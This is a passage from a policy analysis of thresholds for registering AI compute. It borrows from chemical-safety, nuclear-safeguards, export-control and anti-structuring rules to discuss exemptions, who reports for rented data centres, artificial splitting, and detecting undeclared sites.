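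The authority may also overlook a single bad year if the operator shows that it has not exceeded the cap in the past five reporting periods and will not do so again. (These details come from the consolidated text of January 2025. FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, lists a later amendment from May 2025, so operators should check the current version.)

### Chemicals as fractions of a limit

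Ten tonnes of one chemical may be far more dangerous than ten tonnes of another, so the EU's Seveso III directive, which covers sites that store dangerous chemicals, sets a limit for each substance or category of substances. But a site that stays just below several of these limits could still be dangerous.

The solution in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is to express each quantity as a fraction of its own limit and add the fractions:

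q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

Each q is the quantity of a substance on site and each Q is its limit. If the sum reaches 1, the directive applies. Each substance has a lower and an upper limit, so the operator calculates the sum once with each set of limits to find out whether the basic or the stricter duties apply.

The European Parliament and Council set a lower limit of 100 tonnes and an upper limit of 200 tonnes for the substances most toxic to aquatic life, and limits of 200 and 500 tonnes for a less toxic category. A warehouse with 60 tonnes of the first and 90 of the second is below every limit, but its quantities are also added together as fractions of the limits. Using the lower limits, the sum is 60/100 + 90/200 = 1.05, which is above 1, so the warehouse has the basic duties. The stricter duties do not apply, because the sum using the upper limits is only 60/200 + 90/500 = 0.48.

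The operator must add up dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment separately. A compute rule with limits on both speed and memory should likewise add up each one separately. Ten H100s have 62.5% of both the speed and the memory that the amended treaty draft allows without registration. Adding the two fractions would count the same ten chips twice, giving 1.25 and wrongly making the site reportable.

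For chips of different models, adding fractions gives the same answer as converting everything to H100-equivalents, but it is more useful if the limit depends on how the chips are kept. The Seveso Expert Group's non-binding *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives the example of a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The operator should treat these as three substances, each with its own limit, so the 5 tonnes above boiling point do not put the 5,000 tonnes in the strictest category.

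A drafter could similarly set a limit of 16 H100s for chips connected in a cluster and 40 for chips in separate workstations. A laboratory with 8 connected and 16 separate H100s would be exempt because its sum, 8/16 + 16/40, is 0.9, which is below 1. If it connected four of the separate chips to the cluster, the sum would rise to 12/16 + 12/40, or 1.05, and it would have to declare without having bought any chips. This rule is stricter on hardware that is ready for training, but an inspector would have to check the cables as well as the chips.

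### The 2% exclusion and its condition

Seveso III also lets an operator ignore a substance when adding up quantities if the site has no more than 2% of the relevant limit and the substance is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The condition about location can decide whether the directive applies at all. Suppose a warehouse holds 60 tonnes of a substance in the most toxic category, 78 tonnes of one in the less toxic category, and 2 tonnes of another highly toxic substance in drums. As fractions of their limits, the two large quantities add up to 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99. The drums hold exactly 2% of their 100-tonne limit. If they are in a shed at the far end of the site, they count as zero and the warehouse is exempt. If they are next to the main tanks, where a fire among them could cause a much larger release, they add 0.02, which brings the sum to 1.01, and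 the directive applies.

A small site can also matter because of what it is connected to. An office with two H100s might run the program that coordinates training at fifty other sites. A compute rule should therefore exempt a small site only if it has no part in tasks that run at other sites. The operator can determine this more easily than an inspector can, so the rule should require the operator to confirm it.

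The 2% exclusion has no cap on the combined total. Read literally, it would let a site hold fifty substances, each at 2% of its limit, and count them all as zero if each met the location condition, even though together they amount to a full limit. Few chemical sites store fifty dangerous substances in such amounts, but an operator of AI chips could do the equivalent by renting more rooms. A drafter who copies the 2% exclusion should therefore add a cap.

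Seveso III counts the largest quantity of a substance present, or likely to be present, at any one time. The Seveso Expert Group says that exceeding a limit for less than six months still brings a site under the directive. The group also considered a warehouse that always held 20 tonnes of a very toxic substance, 16 of which were supposedly just passing through. All 20 tonnes count, because the warehouse stores that amount continuously even if the individual drums change. For the same reason, a chip dealer that always has 200 H100s in stock should count all 200, even if each one leaves within a week.

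### Nuclear material exempt by the kilogram

Nuclear safeguards limit the total amount of material that can be exempt in each country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and most inspected states have agreements based on a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 37 of the model lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts. The exempt material in the state may never exceed one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with separate caps of 10 to 20 tonnes for less sensitive materials such as natural uranium and thorium.

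Uranium counts towards the kilogram according to its enrichment, which is the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction:

- plutonium counts at its full weight;
- uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as weight × enrichment;
- uranium enriched to less than 20%, but above the natural level, counts as weight × 5 × enrichment².

Suppose a state's universities and hospitals have 0.3 kg of plutonium, 1 kg of uranium enriched to 50% and 20 kg enriched to 5%. These count as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.25 kg, or 1.05 kg in total. This exceeds the 1 kg limit, so the state cannot exempt it all, but it could leave 50 grams of the plutonium under safeguards and exempt the rest. The limit applies to the whole state, so another university with its own small collection would not get a separate kilogram.

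The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so the whole exempt allowance is an eighth of that. This is a sensible way to choose a cap, but it would be hard to apply to compute. If a year-long run to 10^24 FLOP takes 80 H100-equivalents, the cap would be 10 for the whole country, little more than one eight-chip server. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the cap would be 1,000, which would perhaps be workable for a small country.

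Paragraph 36 also exempts material for certain uses, and these exemptions do not count towards the kilogram. One covers gram quantities inside measuring instruments, and another covers recoverable material in non-nuclear products. These exemptions have no national cap, but the state has to ask for them, and the uses make the material awkward to collect. The closest equivalent for compute might be chips built into medical scanners or vehicles. A general exemption for "research use" would be much riskier, because a researcher can change what a chip is doing in seconds.

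Under paragraph 38, safeguards must also apply again to exempt material if anyone is going to process or store it together with safeguarded material. A compute rule could similarly require an operator to declare exempt chips before moving them into a declared cluster or connecting them to it. Otherwise, an operator could add 120 exempt H100s to a declared cluster of 1,000 without reporting the change.

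### What went wrong with the small quantities protocol

In the 1970s the IAEA began to offer a small quantities protocol to states with very little nuclear material, for which even the ordinary paperwork seemed excessive. The protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures. A state qualified if it stayed below the limits in paragraph 37 and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. It then did not have to send the IAEA a first inventory, and the IAEA did not carry out routine inspections there.

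The IAEA could not check whether a state still qualified for the protocol, because the protocol had suspended the reports and inspections that would have shown it. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors tightened the terms. States with an existing or planned facility no longer qualified. The others had to send a first report of their nuclear material, tell the IAEA early about any plan to build a facility, and accept inspections. The new terms applied to an existing protocol only if the state agreed, and some states kept the old version for years.

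A drafter who exempts small operators from all reporting would make the same mistake. An operator with 100 H100-equivalents may qualify for the exemption this year and buy 500 more next year, and the regulator would have no record of it. Asking small operators for a short return from the start is easier than persuading them to begin sending one after they have been exempt.

States that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, must also report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempt under paragraph 37. For these states, the exemption removes most of the inspection work, but the IAEA still knows about the material.

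### A yearly allowance of chips

The United States wrote a small-quantity exemption specifically for AI chips in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Its Low Processing Performance exception let each recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. The White House expected this to cover most orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions.

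The allowance covered all shipments from all exporters together, so a buyer could not get more by using several suppliers. The recipient was the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so twenty subsidiaries of one parent would have shared a single allowance of 1,700 instead of receiving 34,000 in total.

Exporters still had to tell the government about exempt shipments. The buyer had to sign a statement about its earlier purchases, and the exporter had to send a copy to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 30 days of the shipment. A shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s, also required advance notice. The buyer had to notify the Bureau when it had used up the year's allowance.

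In the statement, however, the buyer certified only that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. A buyer with 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign it and order another 200, which would take it over the limit. Exceeding the limit would still have broken the rule, but the second exporter could not have seen this from the form. A better form would state the running total and the size of the new order.

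The annual limit would also suit a compute register badly, because old chips can work alongside new ones. A buyer could receive 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January, for a total of 3,400 within a few weeks. Over three years it could collect 5,100. The IAEA's kilogram limit applies to what a state has at any time, and a register should use the same kind of limit.

The exception did not cap the total that all recipients in a country could receive. The U.S. Department of Commerce separately allocated most countries 790 million TPP each, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027, but the White House said that small orders would not count towards these national caps. Ten recipients in one country using their full allowance in each of the three years would have received about 51,000 H100s, more than the country's allocation, and none would have counted towards it.

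The allowance was never tested in practice because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The Bureau's 2026 rule on exports to China and Macau does not replace the allowance, which was never open to buyers there. Any later small-order exception would appear in the current regulations, so exporters can't rely on the 2025 figures.

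### An absolute or a percentage cap

Someone drafting a compute rule could borrow several kinds of cap from these systems, and the caps' effects vary widely with the operator's size. The comparison below assumes that only sites under 16 H100-equivalents can be exempt. The last column is modeled on the EU's emissions rule, with a minimum allowance of 24, a rate of 2% and a ceiling of 120. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

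| Operator's total | Allowance at 2% | Fixed allowance of 120 | Greater of 24 and 2%, up to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 24 |
| 12,000 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 120 | 120 |

If a percentage were the only limit, the largest operator could leave out 20,000 H100-equivalents, more than the thousand-site company owns. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours if they worked together perfectly. The laboratory with 100 H100-equivalents could leave out only two, although it is the operator least likely to have staff for paperwork. Both inventories would count as equally accurate, but a treaty inspector needs to know how many chips are missing rather than what share of an operator's inventory they represent.

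The large operator's allowance would also grow whenever it bought hardware elsewhere. A new data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would let it hide another 2,000 in small offices. And a percentage saves less work than it seems to, because an operator must count everything to calculate 2% of its total, whereas with a fixed cap it needs to count only the exempt sites.

A fixed cap can let small operators leave out too much of their compute. The laboratory could leave out all 100 of its H100-equivalents if they were spread over enough small sites. This is tolerable in an industrial survey, and even welcome if the regulator wants to spare small firms. The EU's combination is a good compromise for a survey meant to get similar accuracy from every operator, if the ceiling is low enough.

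For a treaty, even 120 H100-equivalents is too high, because at 40% utilisation they could reach 10^24 FLOP in eight months. If the parties want nobody to have more than 16 without registering, the cap on one operator's exempt sites must also be 16. With a higher cap, an operator could exceed 16 without registering by spreading its chips across exempt sites. Under a cap of 16, the operator could still leave out a single workstation in a branch office, but not a dozen workstations at each of ten offices.

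### Per operator or per country

A cap on each operator is easy to apply because the operator knows what it has left out, but it does not limit the combined compute of a thousand unrelated owners with 12 H100-equivalents each. The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft has the same weakness because it applies to each set of chips separately.

A country can stay within a national cap only if someone counts what has been exempted. In nuclear safeguards the state does this, because it has to request each exemption. A compute regulator could likewise make owners apply, and stop granting exemptions once the cap was reached. With a cap of 6,000, the first 500 of the thousand owners to apply would be exempt, and the other 500 would have to declare the same equipment. This is simple to run but hard to justify to the owners who applied too late.

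The regulator could instead estimate the exempt total from chip sales and lower everyone's allowance when that total got too high. Sharing 6,000 equally among the thousand owners would give each an allowance of 6. None of them could then leave out a site of 12, so all thousand would have to declare. This would keep the national total within its limit but double the number of declarations, and the regulator might find at its next review that the allowance could have been higher.

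Neither method is worth the effort for most national registers, because an estimate of what small owners hold is enough. The case for a national cap is stronger in a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could divide its chips among a thousand supposedly unrelated owners. The cap would make that government responsible for the total, whoever formally owned the chips.

### A short declaration or none

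Whatever the cap, the regulator cannot tell whether operators respect it if they report nothing about their exempt sites. One line in the operator's return would help a great deal, for example "10 exempt sites, 120 H100-equivalents, none connected to other sites". The operator would keep the addresses and chip models in its own records and produce them on request. It would not have to send serial numbers, network plans or quarterly updates for those sites.

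The regulator should be careful about accepting conservative estimates, even though they work well for emissions. A factory that overstates its emissions has to give up more allowances, so it has a reason not to exaggerate. An operator that reports 12 chips when it has 8 pays nothing extra. It could later buy four chips illegally, and an inspector would find the 12 it declared. Counting a dozen chips takes a few minutes, so the short declaration should require an actual count and save work by asking for fewer details.

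An operator that goes over the cap should lose the exemption only for the excess. If the company with a thousand sites has ten exempt sites of 12 and adds one H100 to one of them, its exempt total rises from 120 to 121. It could move one of the unchanged sites to the full list, leaving an exempt total of 109 and 991 declared sites. If it lost the whole exemption, one added chip would force it to declare all thousand sites, and it would be tempted not to report the chip.

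The operator may also exceed the cap for a few weeks while it replaces old machines. People running a survey can ignore this, much as the EU can overlook a single bad year in emissions monitoring. In a treaty, the cap should apply every day, as it does for nuclear material, because a violator could use a grace period for a training run and then return the chips.

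## Deciding who reports and preventing artificial splitting

Rules that add up an operator's sites or cap its exemptions work only if everyone agrees who the operator is. The answer is usually obvious when a company keeps its own chips in its own building. In a rented data-centre hall, up to four firms could count as the operator, and each knows something different about the hardware.

### Who knows what

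| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Power supply, floor space, names of tenants | Number and model of chips, who uses them |
| Chip owner | Models, serial numbers, purchase dates | What the chips are doing and, if it leases them out, where they are |
| Cloud provider | Chips, network, customers, hours of use | Its customers' own customers, and what they rent elsewhere |
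| Customer | The workload and all its suppliers | The exact site and hardware |

Landlords are easy to find and can't move their buildings, so a regulator may want to start with them. But many know little about their tenants' equipment. The lawyers' briefing published by Mondaq (2026) says landlords that merely host tenants' servers may have assumed US export controls did not concern them, and advises them to find out who owns the GPUs, who has access to them and what they are used for.

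Cloud providers are the easiest to ask because, as Ansari notes, they already record chip types, chip-hours and network layout for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own service and omit hardware that customers own. Only the customer knows its total compute use, and a customer that wants to hide a large project is the least likely to report it. Chip owners may also be poorly placed to report, since an owner may be a finance company that has never seen the chips.

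Suppose a finance company owns 1,600 H100s in a rented hall. A cloud provider runs them, and two customers rent 1,000 and 600. If the landlord, the finance company, the provider and the customers all report the chips they are involved with, the register shows 6,400 chips. Removing duplicates by address may not help, because the finance company might give its head office address.

The same hall can also be missing from the register. If the law requires owners of at least 1,000 chips to report, and two finance companies each own 800 of the hall's chips, neither has to report. The landlord and the provider own no chips, so they don't report either.

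The best solution is for the firm that runs the chips day to day to file a single entry for the hardware. The landlord would send only the tenants' names and their power supply, and the chip owner would confirm the serial numbers. Customers would report large workloads separately, without adding to the chip total. If nobody declared a hall by the deadline, the landlord would have to identify the firm running it or file the declaration itself.

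### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia will have to decide who reports under the law that its trade minister, Johari, described on 12 November 2026. The government wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each data centre, as well as electricity use and GPU imports. The Vanguard USA reports that 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating. Accounts of the plan differ. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the government was still considering a law and mentions disclosures by companies planning to build, while Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says officials intend to track data centres throughout their lives. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027 if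 the government approves it.

Under the plan, data centres would report how many GPUs they import, but sometimes the tenant imports them. The trade ministry describes Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, as a tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. If the law covered only a landlord's own imports, Speedmatrix's landlord could truthfully report none. The bill should therefore cover all chips on the premises, whoever imported them.

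Johari later narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls. This would spare ordinary data centres some work, but it would let Washington change the scope of Malaysia's register by changing its own list. He has also become more cautious about his claim that tenants re-exported chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying he has seen no documents that prove it.

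The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that this was understandable, because confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Asking landlords for customer data would therefore produce many blank answers unless tenants also had to supply the data.

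### An American duty that starts with the seller

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes a different approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed this threshold.

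The seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale. This is a clever arrangement for new chips because the seller can refuse to deliver, although it knows little about the customers. A data centre needs its own authorisation if it starts to provide that much computing power to a restricted company using chips already in place.

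The 12 million TPP can be at one data centre or spread across "linked" ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The firm says it is unclear whether a provider must add separate restricted customers together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from one provider, each has 6.3 million TPP but together they have 19 million, so whether the provider needs a licence may depend on whether it must add them together.

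Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence, but recipients with US headquarters are exempt. For exempt shipments, exporters must file monthly reports that include the parties, their ultimate parents, the TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not create a register of sites, but these reports come closest to one. Malaysia could ask for similar details instead of designing its own form.

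### What counts as control

One firm may declare a site that counts towards another firm's total. For example, a cloud provider might run a cluster that one customer has rented in full for three years. The provider should declare the hardware, but the regulator should also count it in the customer's total. A workable definition is that a company controls chips if it can decide, through ownership, contract or other means, which tasks they run or who may use them.

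**Subsidiaries.** A parent controls a subsidiary if it holds most of the votes or can appoint most of the board. The regulator should trace control through a chain of subsidiaries one company at a time. If A owns 60% of B and B owns 60% of C, A can direct B and, through B, C, even though multiplying the shares gives A only 36% of C.

When two equal partners run a joint cluster, defining control as "more than 50%" means that neither controls it, whereas "at least 50%" covers both. The second wording is safer, as long as the regulator counts the cluster only once in the national total.

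**Leased capacity.** A customer controls a cluster if it reserves the whole cluster and chooses what runs on it, but not if it buys an hour at a time from a shared pool. A drafter has to set a cutoff between these cases, perhaps 30 days of exclusive use.

**Managed services.** A contractor that maintains a client's chips and follows the client's instructions does not control those chips. The contractor can fill in the declaration, but the chips belong in the client's total.

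The Bureau considers a customer's share of a data centre's use as well as the amount of compute it uses. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says an older control already applies if a restricted company is a data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the use. A company renting 400 of a site's 600 H100s has 67% of the use but is below 12 million TPP, while one renting 1,000 out of 10,000 exceeds 12 million TPP with only 10% of the use. A compute register could likewise use both tests, so that it covers the main user of a small site as well as a large customer with a small share of a huge one.

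Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have faced the same question. The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, a widely used accounting guide, lets them choose between several methods. Under the ownership-share method, a company reports a share of each operation's emissions that matches its ownership share. Under the operational-control method, it reports all the emissions from operations whose policies it can set and none from the others.

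Suppose company A owns 60% of a joint cluster with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Company B owns 40% and runs it.

| Method | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | 600 | 400 |
| Operational control | 0 | 1,000 |
| A uses ownership share, B operational control | 600 | 1,000 |
| A uses operational control, B ownership share | 0 | 400 |

Either method gives the right total if both companies use it, but if they choose differently, the register shows 1,600 or 400. A compute rule should therefore prescribe one method. Operational control is better for declaring sites, because if the rule counted ownership shares and set a minimum of 1,000, neither company would have to declare the cluster. The declaration should still list the owners and their shares, so that the regulator can see who might take over operating the cluster.

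### How banks deal with split transactions

Structuring is best known from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. So if it knows that someone deposited $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, it must file a report.

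Two $9,000 deposits on successive days do not exceed the limit on either day. But if the customer split them to avoid a report, the splitting is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. The offence also covers deposits split among several banks, which no single bank could add up. It deals with people who plan around the simple daily rule, which is enough for most cases.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

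Enforcing the ban on splitting deposits has also caused harm. Tax investigators seized money from small businesses that had made repeated deposits below $10,000, and in 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the cases it reviewed involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. To avoid similar harm, a compute rule should penalise deliberate splitting only when the operator had something to declare and concealed it.

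*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that customers could also use structuring when they rent computing power, whether from one provider or several. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says this is fairly easy to detect within one provider, which can see all its own data centres, but much harder to detect across several. Kryś and colleagues think training methods that need little communication make such splitting considerably more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

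The daily rule for cash would need changes to suit computing, because a training run can last months and a regulator would have to add up a customer's use over a longer period. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers total each customer's use from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days perform about 1.0 × 10^24 operations. If four providers each supply a quarter of this, each sees only about 2.6 × 10^23 operations.

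### Projects that stop just below a limit

Energy projects provide some evidence of how companies respond to size limits. In England, solar farms above 50 MW used to need consent from a government minister, which is generally slower and more expensive to get than permission from a local council. Developers proposed many farms of 49.9 MW. The government took this as a sign that the limit was distorting the market, and raised it to 100 MW at the end of 2025.

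California's Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, including the diesel generators that back up data centres. Operators can apply for an exemption if the plant is no larger than 100 MW. The Laurelwood and Great Oaks South data centres both applied with 99 MW plants. Backup plants just under 50 MW are harder to count because their owners never have to apply to the Commission. A compute register would have the same difficulty counting sites just below its own minimum.

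A threatened lawsuit in Texas alleges that a project artificially divided up a plant. Mondaq's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated Or Unchallenged* reports that the dispute concerns air permits for on-site power at a San Antonio data centre and whether the site's emission sources should be counted together.

A cluster of projects just below a limit is strong evidence that the limit affects decisions, but it can't show which developers would have built something larger. Some solar farms of 49.9 MW, for example, may have had no room for more panels. A regulator should use the cluster to review the limit and choose whom to question, without treating every project near the limit as suspicious.

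### Design choices and evasion

A developer that builds a 49.9 MW solar farm usually does nothing wrong, because the farm really is smaller and the planning application says so. Lawyers openly advise clients on how to structure projects to stay outside a rule. Mondaq's *Structuring Behind-the-Meter Generation To Manage FERC Jurisdiction*, a guide to on-site power for data centres, says, "Structure determines jurisdiction". For example, a company that generates and uses its own electricity makes no sale, so the federal rules on wholesale sales don't apply.

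Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives similar advice on the November export rule, suggesting that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Cutting the links between sites stops them from working together in the way that concerned the Bureau, but a provider that removes the links from its network diagram and keeps using them is evading the rule.

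Buying 15 chips instead of 17 to avoid a 16-chip limit is lawful. Buying 17 and registering two in a friend's name is evasion, because the buyer can still use all 17 and has hidden that. A company with 12 chips at each of a thousand sites is a harder case. If the law sets only a minimum per site, the company has broken no rule and concealed nothing, even if it chose 12 to stay below the minimum. The legislature should fix this by counting a company's chips across all its sites, rather than asking a court to punish a company that complied with the law.

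### Rules against splitting

**Adding affiliates' sites together** should be the main protection against artificial splitting, because it doesn't require proof of anyone's motives. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least 50% owned by them. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the owners' shares are added together, so two blacklisted companies with 30% and 25% would bring a firm under the rule. The Bureau suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and exporters should check whether it has since returned. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) adds that a significant minority stake is a warning sign. A compute regulator could similarly ask about stakes of 25% or more, but add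 sites together automatically only where an owner has control.

An affiliation test cannot combine neighbouring sites whose owners are unrelated. Pennsylvania's model terms for connecting large electricity users apply to one customer at 50 MW, or to several closely located customers at 100 MW together, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). Two neighbours with 49 MW each would stay below both limits, but a third of the same size would take them over the combined limit. Utilities may also apply the terms to customers below 50 MW, which discourages customers from staying just under that limit to avoid them.

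BAAJA's 20 MW test already counts planned phases. For chips, a signed purchase order is better evidence of planned growth than a company's ambitions. If firm orders counted toward a minimum of 10,000 chips, a company with 9,000 chips and firm orders for 3,000 more would have to declare. The register should list ordered chips separately so that a cancelled order doesn't look like missing hardware.

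A customer that uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP each quarter stays below a quarterly limit of 10^24 but uses 1.6 × 10^24 in a year. A rolling twelve-month total would reveal this. It would also add up unrelated small projects, so a customer that crosses the limit should be asked what it was doing, not presumed to have trained one large model.

A purpose test lets the regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid reporting. It catches schemes the drafter did not foresee, such as selling a site to a friendly company with an option to buy it back. But purpose is hard to prove, and honest companies can't be sure how an official will judge them. The test is useful as a backstop if the regulator publishes examples and answers questions in advance.

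**Graduated duties** give operators less reason to stay below a limit, because crossing it means only a slightly longer form. A drafter could add a middle step, requiring ownership details from sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, between the short form for sites above 16 and the detailed questions for those above 10,000. Operators are unlikely to reorganise a company just to avoid the short form. Graduated duties work less well in a treaty, where crossing the limit may trigger inspections or a prohibition even if the paperwork increases gradually.

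**Sharing information between providers.** Section 314(b), a US anti-money-laundering law, lets banks exchange information about suspicious customers with some protection from lawsuits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a similar platform for cloud providers. Competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* says that US authorities have accepted properly designed sharing of information about cyber-security threats, and that Congress could give explicit protection. It also suggests private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the others.

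That method would find a shared customer only if both providers knew it by the same identity, so they would need to check who owns each customer. Reporting to the regulator would also be simpler for providers than reporting to each other. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP in a year and providers reported every customer above 10^23, the regulator would receive all four reports in the earlier example and could add them up. A customer would need more than ten providers to pass the limit without being reported. These reports would omit any hardware the customer owned, so the customer should also have to declare its own total.

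### Privacy, secrecy and legal uncertainty

Customers may object that a register of their computing use would let officials watch their research. The regulator doesn't need their data or code to add up chip-hours, as Ansari notes of one such proposal, but officials can still tell from chip-hours that a company has started training a new model. Providers should therefore report only customers above a fairly high limit, so that a student who rents one GPU for a weekend never appears in the register. The regulator should also delete the records once the look-back period has passed.

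Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to sharing information between companies than to reporting it to the state. A landlord may not want rivals to know its tenants, and a chip owner may not want its landlord to know how much hardware it has. Tan recommends a secure, confidential reporting channel for Malaysia. Each party could send its part of the entry directly to the regulator under a common site number, without seeing the others' answers. A statutory duty should also expressly override confidentiality clauses, so that an operator doesn't have to choose between breaking the law and breaking a contract.

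Critics can find good examples of legal uncertainty in the November export rule. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but the rule does not expressly define that phrase, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. The Bureau also says that renting out such computing power was already illegal under its 2023 rules, a claim that National Law Review finds surprising and Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

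Preventing schemes that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose inevitably creates some uncertainty. A drafter can limit it by setting fixed numbers for the ordinary duty to report and allowing judgement only in the rare cases of suspected splitting. New definitions should apply only to later reporting periods, and an operator that misreads one in good faith should be able to correct its return without a penalty. The thousand-site company could then work out by simple addition that it has to declare, and would need a lawyer only if it wanted to argue that some of the sites were not its own.

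## Checking for sites that were not declared

An honest company can use rules like these to work out what it has to declare, but a regulator also has to find the companies that declare too little. A threshold can be lawful, precise and easy for an operator to apply, yet impossible for anyone else to check. For example, any laboratory can tell whether it exceeds the 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty draft, but MIRI itself doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters that small.

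Inspecting declared sites doesn't solve the problem of undeclared ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking how known data centres are used. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem similarly and conclude that the search is the first part to fail as the size limit falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more of those buildings to rule out.

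### What is visible at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten considered four sizes of facility. Their main clue is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | Large industrial sites | Reliable |
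| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Infeasible from outside |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 MW of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and the 16-chip limit is less than a sixth of that capacity.

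Epoch AI also looks for cooling equipment, and estimates a data centre's capacity by counting the cooling units and the fans on each one. This works best with images that show details of 30 centimetres or less. Its researchers also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. These records are unlikely to reveal a laboratory with 17 H100s, because it needs neither new land nor a turbine.

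These assessments assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if somebody is, inspectors can't rule out hidden facilities even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Four missed sites

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. One study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but it can't rule out detecting smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect more than public researchers can.

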